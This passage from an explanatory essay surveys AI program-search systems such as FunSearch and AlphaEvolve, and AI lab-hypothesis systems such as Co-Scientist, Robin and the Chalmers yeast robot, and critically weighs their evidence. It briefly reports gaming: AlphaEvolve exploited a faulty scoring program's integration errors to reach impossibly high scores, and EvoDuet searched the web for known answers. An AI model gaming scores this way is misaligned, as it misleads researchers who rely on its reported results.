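Nobody has proved that this packing is the best possible. The circles' total area πΣr² cannot exceed 1, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

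$$\Big(\sum r\Big)^2 \le 26\sum r^2 \le \frac{26}{\pi},$$

so the sum is at most 2.877. Agarwal (2026), in *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square*, lowered this limit to 2.717, about 3% above the best known packing. The scoring program can therefore rank any two packings exactly, but it gives no sign of how much improvement remains.

### FunSearch

A program that builds a good answer is often much shorter than the answer. FunSearch, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), therefore searches among programs. The user supplies a scoring program and can also supply a skeleton, which is a working program with one function left for the model to write.

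Their main example was the cap set problem. Each point is a list of n entries, each 0, 1 or 2, and the aim is to collect as many points as possible with no three on a line. When n is 8, there are too many possible collections to check them all. The skeleton adds one point at a time, always taking the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. The model writes only the function that assigns the priorities.

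In each round, the software picks two earlier priority functions, favouring short ones with high scores. It puts them in a prompt, the better one last, followed by the header of a new function with no body. The model fills in the new function, and the software runs it, scores the resulting set and stores the function if it works. To stop the search from settling on one idea too early, the software keeps several separate populations. Every four hours it empties the worse half of these populations and restarts each from a good program in a surviving population.

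FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found it, and the experiments sampled on the order of a million programs from the model. The model was Codey, a fast coding model from 2023, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that the exact choice of model mattered little. They describe the model as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". The skeleton, the score and the large number of attempts seem to account for most of the result.

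People also contributed during the search. A related problem is to determine how fast the largest cap sets grow with the dimension. FunSearch first raised the best lower bound on this growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically. When they restricted the search to sets with that symmetry, the bound rose to 2.2202, so most of the gain came after people had changed the search space.

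### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same loop as FunSearch but gives the model more to do. The model can edit whole files of several hundred lines, whereas FunSearch evolved functions of 10 to 20 lines. Prompts can include background literature and earlier results. The system used two general models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for speed and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better suggestions, and needed thousands of model calls rather than millions.

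For many mathematical problems, the evolved program is itself a search method. In the circle problem, the program could move the centres slightly at random and then enlarge the radii with a standard optimiser. The software gives each program the best packing so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. One slow call to the model can therefore start a fast search through a huge number of packings. AlphaEvolve used this method to raise the best known sum of radii from 2.634 to 2.6358.

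Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. At Google, it produced a short rule for assigning jobs to machines. The rule did better than the existing one on recent workloads kept out of the search, and after deployment it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

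*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, the mathematician Terence Tao and a colleague (2025), extended the trial to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results in most cases and improved on several. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most.

The study also compared a strong model with one that cost 15 to 30 times less per token (a short piece of text), and found that the value of the better model depended on the difficulty of the problem. On one of the easier problems, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but was still the cheapest way to beat the published bound, for a few dollars. On a harder problem, about Nikodym sets, it failed to find the most elaborate constructions.

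Sometimes the model had already learned the answer. In a classical inequality of Fourier analysis, the best function is a bell curve, and AlphaEvolve proposed it within about two rounds. It did worse on another solved inequality, which the model apparently did not recognise. It reached 1.508, or 1.533 with hints, while the true value is 1.5675. In an early experiment with a faulty scoring program, AlphaEvolve found irregular functions that exploited errors in the numerical integration and got impossibly high scores.

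Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results within reach of current mathematics that nobody had taken the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

### Where the records stand

Most of AlphaEvolve's best-known records have since fallen:

| Problem | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | Best since |
|---|---|---|---|
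| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | 604 |
| Sum of radii of 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.635983 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.50286 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.9626 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380868 |

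The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. For circles in the plane, it is six. The autocorrelation inequalities concern the shape produced by combining a function with shifted copies of itself. Erdős's problem is to divide the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal-sized groups so that no difference between members of the two groups occurs too often.

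Most of the later figures come from EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents submit solutions to open problems and discuss them. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, report 11 new records there by May 2026. They credit another system, SimpleTES, with the best result on Erdős's problem.

A language model is not always necessary. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026) applied standard optimisation software to circle packing and raised the best known sum for 32 circles from 2.93794 to 2.93957. The answer for 26 circles is now easy to look up, so a new system's success on that problem should not count as a discovery. *EvoDuet* (2026), which combines program search with web search, sent queries for the coordinates of a packing near 2.6359.

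### Simple baselines with the same budget

The records show that program search works, but not whether it needs populations, islands and selection rules. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, using nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they ran ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system from the company Sakana AI. Risi works there, and a ShinkaEvolve developer helped with the runs, so the team had no obvious motive to make the system look bad.

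They compared it with two much simpler procedures:

- *Independent sampling* sends the model the same prompt again and again and keeps the best program. This is best-of-k sampling with no memory at all.
- *Sequential conditioned sampling* generates 20 programs, then shows the model three that ran successfully and asks for another program, until it has 20 new ones. It continues for ten generations and then starts afresh. It chooses the three at random, so a high score gives a program no advantage until the final selection.

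Each method had $20 per problem for model calls. All used Gemini 2.5 models. The baselines used only the strongest version, while ShinkaEvolve mixed it with cheaper ones. All methods received the same prompts, which contained very little mathematical advice. The table gives the results, with AlphaEvolve's published figures for reference.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
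|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
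| Ratio of largest to smallest distance, 16 points | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| 26 circles | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems and AlphaEvolve's published figures on four. Independent sampling did so on four and two, respectively. The baselines took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because many of their programs can run at once.

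Sequential sampling's score of six out of nine consists of four wins and two ties. With three losses and only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, this is too little evidence to show that sequential sampling is better. But ShinkaEvolve has tens of settings, compared with three for sequential sampling, and the results give no sign that the added complexity is worthwhile at this budget.

The pattern was similar outside mathematics. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming tasks that call for good approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems, with 50 programs per method. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system designed for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions, but independent sampling did so in only two. Some feedback clearly helps when a first attempt almost never runs, and here even the baselines needed an added step in which the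 model read error messages and repaired its code.

### Formulation and hints

When very different search methods reach the same value, the limit may come from how people formulated the problem. Gideoni and colleagues tested this on the uncertainty inequality, where every method had stopped at 0.3521.

The inequality concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Let A(f) be the distance from the origin beyond which f is never negative. For even functions with f(0) and f̂(0) no greater than zero, A(f) and A(f̂) cannot both be very small. Their product always stays at or above some positive number C, and the problem asks how large C can be:

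$$A(f)\,A(\hat f) \ge C.$$

Any single function that meets the conditions gives an upper limit on C, so the search looks for a function with a small product. AlphaEvolve's formulation allowed only functions of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{n=0}^{3} \alpha_n H_{4n}\big(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x\big)\,e^{-\pi x^2},$$

where the H are fixed polynomials, called Hermite polynomials, and the search chooses the coefficients α. Such a function equals its own Fourier transform, so the product is simply A(f)².

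Gideoni and colleagues let the sum run to n = 7 instead of 3 and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, both baselines and ShinkaEvolve then reached 0.3482. AlphaEvolve's search had improved the earlier figure by 0.0002, from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The new formulation improved it by a further 0.0039, about twenty times as much, with all three methods.

The figure of 0.3482 is a controlled demonstration, not a record. Georgiev and colleagues reached 0.3216 by having AlphaEvolve choose where the function touches zero. They also note that mathematicians had already proved a bound of 0.3283 and announced one of 0.3102. The 0.3523 that AlphaEvolve improved on was therefore the best figure only for one way of writing the function.

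The second autocorrelation inequality shows a similar effect. Its candidates are step functions, which have a constant value on each interval, or step. When Gideoni and colleagues allowed only ten steps, all their methods ended at 0.867 or 0.868. AlphaEvolve later reached 0.961 with 50,000 steps. A longer run and better search methods also contributed to that gain.

People can also help by putting advice in the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing gives the best known sum, suggests larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and names a suitable optimiser. ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three with the minimal prompt. These few runs are weak evidence on their own. If the advice had no effect and four of the six runs succeeded, all three advised runs would be among the successes one time in five.

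The same advice made both baselines slightly worse, with sums of 2.626 and 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the advice was written to correct ShinkaEvolve's particular mistakes. Comparing systems that each use their own prompt may therefore measure the prompts more than the systems.

Georgiev and colleagues saw larger effects of advice. One of their problems was to find small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points such that every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In one case, AlphaEvolve found only fairly large sets until the mathematicians told it that a certain smaller size was possible, without saying how to reach it. It soon found much smaller sets and eventually matched that size. On another problem, it could not beat the published bound of 2.6571 until they gave it code for a classical construction, after which it reached 2.6390. They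 report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem was using it.

### Evidence for the more elaborate systems

The kissing number in 11 dimensions is the clearest case against the simple baselines. AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres, while both baselines found 438. ShinkaEvolve, which is also evolutionary, found only 402, so the evolutionary method alone cannot explain AlphaEvolve's lead. The baselines and ShinkaEvolve all fell far short of 582, which was the record for about 40 years until 2022.

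Google has not published the cost of AlphaEvolve's run, but Gideoni and colleagues think it was probably much more than $20 and that the prompts contained more expert knowledge. The score may have mattered too. In the AlphaEvolve experiments, the scoring program fixed the number of spheres and added up the overlaps between them, so a nearly valid arrangement scored better than a poor one. A score that only counts valid spheres gives a search much less guidance. The gap of 155 spheres therefore reflects differences in budget, expert knowledge and problem formulation as well as in search method.

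In an ablation, Novikov and colleagues isolated the method's contribution by comparing the full AlphaEvolve with a version that always showed the model the same starting program, using the same amount of computation. The full system scored clearly better on kissing numbers and matrix multiplication, on average over three runs. Replacing the mix of models with a single small one also lowered scores on matrix multiplication. The first result is good evidence that building on earlier programs helps on hard problems when a lot of computation is available. But sequential sampling also builds on earlier programs, and the ablation did not include anything like it, so the benefit of AlphaEvolve's more complicated selection rules remains unclear.

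*CodeEvolve* (2025) provides evidence that the design of the search matters. This open-source system beat both ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, another open-source program, on six of nine problems with matched settings and budgets. Gideoni and colleagues also got poor results with OpenEvolve, whose best sum of radii for 26 circles was 2.541, the same as the simple grid with one small circle in a gap. A badly chosen procedure can evidently limit a model's results, even if the best procedures are simple.

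Complex systems might still outperform simple ones at larger budgets, though Gideoni and colleagues doubt it. They cite a 2026 study of formal proofs in which a very simple procedure was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

### Scored search in other sciences

Google's Empirical Research Assistance extends scored search from mathematics to data analysis. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues describe it in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (*Nature*, 2026). A scientist supplies a task, data and a measure of quality. A language model writes and rewrites the analysis program, and a tree search selects which version to develop next. The prompts can include methods from published papers, which the model may combine.

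According to the 2025 preprint, the system produced 40 new methods for analysing data from single cells that beat the best human-made methods on a public leaderboard. It also produced 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Other tasks included predicting nerve activity in zebrafish, classifying satellite images and computing difficult integrals. *CVEvolve* (2026) applies a similar approach to processing scientific data.

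Scores in these fields measure the goal less directly than packing scores do. The sum of the radii is the very quantity a packing program is meant to maximize, but accuracy on past hospital admissions only suggests how well a model will forecast the next wave. A search that tries hundreds of programs will find some that fit the past partly by luck. Gideoni and colleagues measured this effect by having several systems design scaffolds for answering competition mathematics questions. The winning scaffolds were more than 10 percentage points less accurate on a held-out test from the following year than on the questions used to select them. Majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers from the model, lost only about 5 points and ended up more accurate than all of them. The safest test of a forecasting model uses data collected after the search has ended.

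The range of fields does show that the base model has broad knowledge. DENDRAL's rules for mass spectra would have been useless for forecasting an epidemic, whereas one language model can write plausible programs for both tasks without new rules from experts. The range is less impressive as evidence about the scaffold, which runs a program, reads its score and asks for a better program in every field. In Google's examples, scientists had already decided what to predict, collected the data and agreed on a measure of success, so adding similar tasks from other sciences would not test whether a system can decide what is worth measuring.

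That preparation can take far longer than the search. Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few hours per problem, but mathematicians had already stated most of those problems as quantities to maximize or minimize. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts working with AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions.

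Agents have begun to do some of this work themselves. On EinsteinArena, one agent working on the kissing number noticed that the official score was hard to optimise and replaced it with a simpler function, which reduced the overlaps between spheres to almost nothing. The agent then saw that the products describing the angles between spheres were close to whole numbers, rounded them and obtained an exact arrangement of 594 spheres. Later work found 496 vectors common to all the arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres, and a search in a larger algebraic space led to one of 604. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) reports new lower bounds in nineteen dimensions and argues that open-ended research requires changing the representation when it becomes limiting.

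These agents changed the formulation, which Gideoni and colleagues had found to matter most. In all nine of the problems that Gideoni and colleagues studied, people had set the formulation. People still wrote the scoring program that served as the final test of the agents' work. It is also hard to know how much the agents did alone, because EinsteinArena does not require anyone to disclose who runs an agent or what instructions it received.

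## Hypotheses tested in the laboratory

Experiments on living cells are slower and less consistent than checking a circle packing with a program, which takes a fraction of a second and gives the same answer every time. To find out whether a drug kills leukaemia cells, someone has to grow the cells, expose them to the drug for three or four days and repeat the experiment to see how much of the result was chance. Much of the work of AI systems for biology is therefore choosing which few hypotheses to test. Google, the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have each built such a system and tested some of its hypotheses on living cells. In all three, the designers divided the work among agents, each a language model with a fixed role and its own instructions and tools.

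### Co-Scientist's division of labour

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that takes a scientist's research goal, written in ordinary language with any constraints, and returns a ranked list of hypotheses with suggested experiments. All the system's agents ran on Gemini 2.0, which Google has since replaced with newer models.

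The generation agent searches the literature, simulates debates between experts and writes the first hypotheses. The reflection agent reviews them, quickly discarding obviously flawed ideas and then checking the rest against the literature. It can also break a hypothesis into its assumptions and test each one separately. The ranking agent ranks hypotheses by comparing them in pairs. The evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses and adds each result to the ranking as a new hypothesis, so a bad revision cannot replace a good original.

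Two further agents support these four. One groups similar hypotheses. The other summarises recurring criticisms, and the software adds its summary to the other agents' prompts for the next round. A supervisor agent allocates computation among the roles. The base model does not change during a run, so anything the system learns is in the text that the agents pass to each other.

### Ranking by tournament

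Co-Scientist orders hypotheses with Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. Each hypothesis starts at 1200. In a match, the ranking agent compares two hypotheses and picks the better one, after a simulated debate of several turns if both rank highly. In the standard Elo system, a hypothesis with rating $R_A$ should beat one with rating $R_B$ with probability

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

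After a match, hypothesis A's rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $E_A$ is its expected chance of winning, and $K$ sets the size of the steps. With $K = 32$, a common value in chess, a match between two new hypotheses moves their ratings from 1200 to 1216 for the winner and 1184 for the loser. A hypothesis rated 1200 is expected to beat one rated 1400 only 24% of the time, so it gains 24 points if it wins, while the favourite would gain only 8.

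The winner gains as many rating points as the loser loses, so a rating only compares a hypothesis with others in the same tournament, and the top-rated hypothesis may still be a bad one.

Across 203 research goals, hypotheses generated late in a run received higher ratings than earlier ones, which Gottweis and colleagues interpret as self-improvement. But the judge is also a Gemini model, and the other agents receive summaries of its criticisms. Ratings would rise even if the system were only learning to produce hypotheses that its own judge rates highly. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings have no independent ground truth.

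Experts also compared Co-Scientist with OpenAI's o1 and two versions of Gemini 2.0, all working without the scaffold. They ranked the four systems' answers to 11 research goals without knowing which system had written which. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. But if the experts had no preference, every system would be expected to average 2.5, and with 11 goals an average typically varies by about 0.34 by chance. The rankings are therefore very weak evidence that the scaffold helps, even though it used far more computation than a single answer from a plain model.

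### What each agent adds

Some of the ablations used GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Three of the comparisons below use AUC, the probability that a reviewer scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for a reviewer who guesses.

| Part tested | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search during review | Novelty score for ideas already in print, out of 10 (lower is better) | 6.14 | 2.38 |
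| Literature search during review | AUC on GPQA | 0.643 | 0.651 |
| Evolution agent | Precision on GPQA | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| Evolution agent | Quality of hypotheses, scored automatically | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Summary of recurring criticisms | AUC on a purpose-built dataset | 0.521 | 0.597 |
| Summary of recurring criticisms | AUC on the hardest GPQA questions | 0.629 | 0.634 |

Literature search has the clearest benefit, because without it the reviewer rated published ideas as fairly novel. The other gains are smaller, and two are too small to matter much. Even with these additions, the reviewer ranked the correct answer above the wrong one only about 60% to 65% of the time, which makes it a weak filter for choosing experiments.

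None of these ablations measured whether a part of the system improves laboratory results. Gottweis and colleagues expect newer models to improve it, but they report no run with a different base model.

### Drugs for leukaemia and liver fibrosis

In the leukaemia study, people chose the disease and limited the first search to 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer. Oncologists received the 30 top-ranked candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia and chose five for laboratory tests. Three of the five inhibited the leukaemia cells. An expert spent less than an hour writing the goal, and the final selection took about three hours.

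Doctors had already tried binimetinib, the most potent of the three, on leukaemia patients in a clinical trial, where it had little effect on its own. Co-Scientist suggested giving it instead to patients who had not yet had treatment.

The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts picked three from the list, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. The usual measure of potency is the concentration that halves cell growth or survival, so a lower number means a stronger drug.

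| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 needed (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| Non-leukaemia control | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the control cells. But two of the four leukaemia lines were less sensitive to the drug than the control, so a dose strong enough to stop them would probably harm healthy cells first.

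Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations, which the team tested in two leukaemia cell lines. Two were synergistic (more effective than the drugs' separate effects would predict) in both lines, and another four were synergistic in only one.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that such results support only the claim that the system, under expert guidance, generated candidates that worked in cells. They are even weaker evidence about which part of the system was responsible, because the laboratory did not test drugs picked at random from the same list or proposed by Gemini without the scaffold. The successes could have come from the tournament, the model's knowledge of pharmacology or the oncologists' selection.

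The liver study did compare Co-Scientist's suggestions with a human's. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs to treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Co-Scientist proposed three targets among the proteins that control which genes are active, along with drugs that act on them. Peltz's group tested the drugs on organoids, small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Drugs for two of the three targets reduced scarring without harming the cells, including vorinostat, which US regulators had already approved for a cancer. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Peltz also chose two drugs from his own reading and experience, and neither worked.

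Five drugs are too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses better. If two of the five drugs work, both would be among Co-Scientist's three picks 30% of the time by chance.

### Was the gene-transfer answer already in print?

Co-Scientist's best-known result needed no new experiment. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. These pieces build their own protein shell but need a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to enter a new cell. The team wanted to know how the same pieces had reached so many species of bacteria.

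The researchers had already found the answer in experiments but had not published it. In Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Penadés says they deliberately gave the system a question they had explored themselves. Within two days Co-Scientist returned five hypotheses. The first correctly proposed that the DNA takes tails from many kinds of phage, each giving access to different bacteria.

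Critics objected that much of this was already in print. In 2023 Penadés's team had published a paper describing how these pieces of DNA take phage tails, and Co-Scientist had that paper when it answered. The critics argued that the system had only combined published facts.

The reply is that a decisive step was missing from the literature. In 2023 the team thought that the DNA could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. Later experiments showed that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell, but those results were still unpublished. Penadés asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and it did not. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Penadés and colleagues, 2025) also reports that some of the other four hypotheses opened new lines of research in the team's laboratories.

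Both sides are largely right about the facts. Co-Scientist had most of the pieces of the answer, and the remaining step was to drop a restriction that the experts had believed in. It may simply have overlooked the restriction, which would be useful but is different from having a reason to doubt it. Someone who knows the answer can also word a question in a way that hints at it, even unintentionally. One question from such a person cannot show how often Co-Scientist would be right about a question that nobody has answered.

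### Robin and macular degeneration

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang et al., 2025) describes a system that also analyses the experiments and uses the results to propose new ones. It has three specialised agents. Crow writes short summaries of the literature, Falcon writes longer reports, and Finch analyses data by writing and running code. OpenAI's o4-mini generated the hypotheses, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged them.

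The researchers gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a common cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten possible causes, each with a laboratory test. The judge ranked a test of phagocytosis highest. Phagocytosis is the process by which cells engulf and digest material. A layer of cells at the back of the eye uses this process to clear waste from the light-sensing cells, and the process works less well in patients with the disease. After reading about 400 more papers, Robin proposed 30 existing drugs that might improve phagocytosis.

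Robin also ranks its ideas by tournament, but it uses the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which gives every candidate a strength s:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}.$$

This is the Elo curve on a different scale, but Robin estimates all the strengths together after the last match, so the order of the matches does not matter. Thirty drugs make 435 possible pairs, and the software picked 300 of them at random.

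Experts compared pairs of hypotheses, and another language model turned their choices into the criteria in the judge's prompt. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten. The judge gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. This greater consistency does not show that the judge was better at picking drugs that work.

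Ghareeb and colleagues originally let the model decide which tool to use next. It almost always used the tools in the same order, so they replaced this choice with a fixed sequence of steps. On this task, the model's planning apparently contributed very little, but the model did supply the content of each step, such as the causes, tests and drugs it proposed.

### From the first hit to ripasudil

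People did all the laboratory work and made some of the scientific choices. Robin had suggested testing whether the eye cells engulf fragments of light-sensing cells, as they do in the eye. The researchers instead used bacterial particles that glow once a cell has taken them in, because these were easier to get. They looked up doses in the literature and used the highest if there were several.

Researchers first tested Robin's top five suggestions. Finch's analysis showed that the compound Y-27632 increased phagocytosis, an effect already known from earlier work on such cells. Robin then proposed measuring which genes the compound switches on, and the experiment showed a threefold increase in the activity of *ABCA1*, which helps cells remove fats.

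In a second round the researchers tested ten more drugs, and the best was ripasudil, a glaucoma treatment approved in Japan. It blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632. Finch's analysis showed a 7.5-fold increase in phagocytosis, but a human's analysis of the same experiment showed only a 1.75-fold increase. The human also subtracted background light, but there was so little of it that this is unlikely to explain the gap. Ripasudil appeared to work better than Y-27632, but the researchers used it at five times the concentration. Ghareeb and colleagues say that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure.

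*Nature* published the Robin study on 19 May 2026, together with the Co-Scientist paper. In an update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) report further validation in stem cells from the human retinal pigment epithelium, the layer that Robin chose to target. They also report a second candidate, KL001, meant to improve phagocytosis by changing the cells' daily rhythm. Nobody has yet shown that either drug helps patients. Robin's candidates still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Nature Asia's press release on both papers.

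The novelty of ripasudil is also debatable. Researchers had already proposed drugs of this class for the other main form of macular degeneration and had linked Y-27632 to phagocytosis. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Andrew White, one of Robin's developers, responds to people who call the idea obvious in retrospect by saying that its obviousness matters less than whether it helps patients. That is reasonable for medicine, but the obviousness matters a lot for judging the model. Going from a known compound to an approved drug of the same class is useful, but it is a short step that a pharmacologist could also take.

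The 2025 preprint reports no experiments that remove any of Robin's agents or change the base model. It shows how closely the judge and Finch match human experts, but not whether a single model with a search engine would also have found ripasudil.

### The yeast laboratory at Chalmers

Language models had a much smaller role in the third system, which uses Eve, the successor to the robot scientist Adam. Chalmers announced the work in September 2026, in Wik's *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, but a preprint had appeared in 2025. The language model was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

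Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, used automated reasoning to generate hypotheses from about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast, such as which mutants tolerate which chemicals. A program searched these facts for logical rules, and a statistical model linked the rules to measured levels of amino acids in thousands of mutants. This produced 1,933 hypotheses of the same form, such as "yeast that tolerates lithium poorly has less arginine". Each suggests an experiment, such as adding arginine to see whether the yeast tolerates lithium better.

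GPT-4o wrote the experimental plan. One agent drafted several versions, a second chose the best, and a third converted it into instructions for the robots. The software also chose a control, an amino acid that should not matter for the hypothesis. People checked each plan for safety, prepared chemicals, occasionally moved plates, and carried files between unconnected machines.

The robots grew yeast for 20 hours with and without the stressful chemical and the added nutrient. The software measured total growth G and fitted an equation that, leaving out the control, looks like this:

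$$\log G = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Stress} + \beta_2\,\text{Nutrient} + \beta_3\,(\text{Stress}\times\text{Nutrient}).$$

The important number is β₃, which shows whether the nutrient changes the effect of the stress. A mass spectrometer also measured whether the nutrient had built up inside the cells, as each hypothesis assumed.

The team evaluated nine hypotheses, eight with new experiments and one with data it already had. The last column shows whether the team judged the effect specific to the nutrient after comparing it with the control.

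| Nutrient and stress | Predicted growth under stress | Result | Specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine, caffeine | Lower | As predicted | Yes |
| Glutamate, spermine | Lower | As predicted | Yes |
| Glutamate, formic acid | Lower | Opposite | No |
| Glutamine, acetic acid | Higher | Opposite | No |
| Lysine, concentrated sugar | Lower | Opposite | Yes |
| Arginine, lithium | Higher | No clear effect | No |
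| Proline, lactic acid | Higher | No clear effect | No |
| Aminoadipate, formic acid | Higher | As predicted | Yes |
| Proline, formic acid | Lower | No clear effect | No |

Three of the nine predictions about growth were correct and specific. Of these, only the hypothesis about arginine and caffeine passed every test, because in the other two the nutrient did not build up inside the cells as expected.

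Of the six clear effects, three were in the predicted direction and three in the opposite, which is what chance alone would give on average. The control amino acids also had statistically significant effects in all seven of the first experiments. Yeast under stress evidently responds to many nutrients, so finding some response is weak evidence that a hypothesis is good.

The aminoadipate result is interesting because the system derived it from its own earlier data on formic acid. But both compounds are highly toxic to yeast. Brunnsåker and colleagues mention that the combination may only look like a partial rescue, because once one compound has almost stopped growth, the other can do little further damage.

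The study reports no ablation and no results from another base model. Since GPT-4o did not generate the hypotheses, their success rate is almost no evidence of its scientific ability. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that hand-written rules could have replaced the language model in some steps, though writing them would have taken more expert time. The model performed poorly on hypotheses that combined several conditions and sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong.

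### Why a limited hypothesis space helps

Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, point out that biomedical tests are slow, expensive, and only partly informative. When a laboratory can run only a few tests, a list of mostly false hypotheses is an even bigger problem than it was for POPPER. Suppose a laboratory can run 20 experiments, each of which detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect.

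| Share of hypotheses that are true | Real effects detected | False alarms | Share of positive results that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 7% |

With the second set of hypotheses, the laboratory will probably find nothing real, and most of its positive results will be wrong. A program search can work even if only one candidate in 200, or one in a million, is good, because it can test them all and its score gives no false positives. A biology laboratory needs a good list of hypotheses before it starts. People can provide that list by restricting the search to approved drugs, as in the leukaemia study, or a better model could do so by judging ideas more accurately.

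Noise also increases the number of measurements each test needs. Random error falls with the square root of the number of repetitions, so halving it takes four times as many. The yeast team grew at least ten cultures for every condition, and about a third of its 976 mass spectrometer measurements were quality checks. The team tested less than half a percent of its 1,933 hypotheses.

As with structural causal models, fixing the form of the hypothesis also determines most of the experiment's design. The same robots, growth time and analysis worked for every nutrient in the yeast study. One hypothesis needed no new experiment because the team had already tested that nutrient and stress together as a control.

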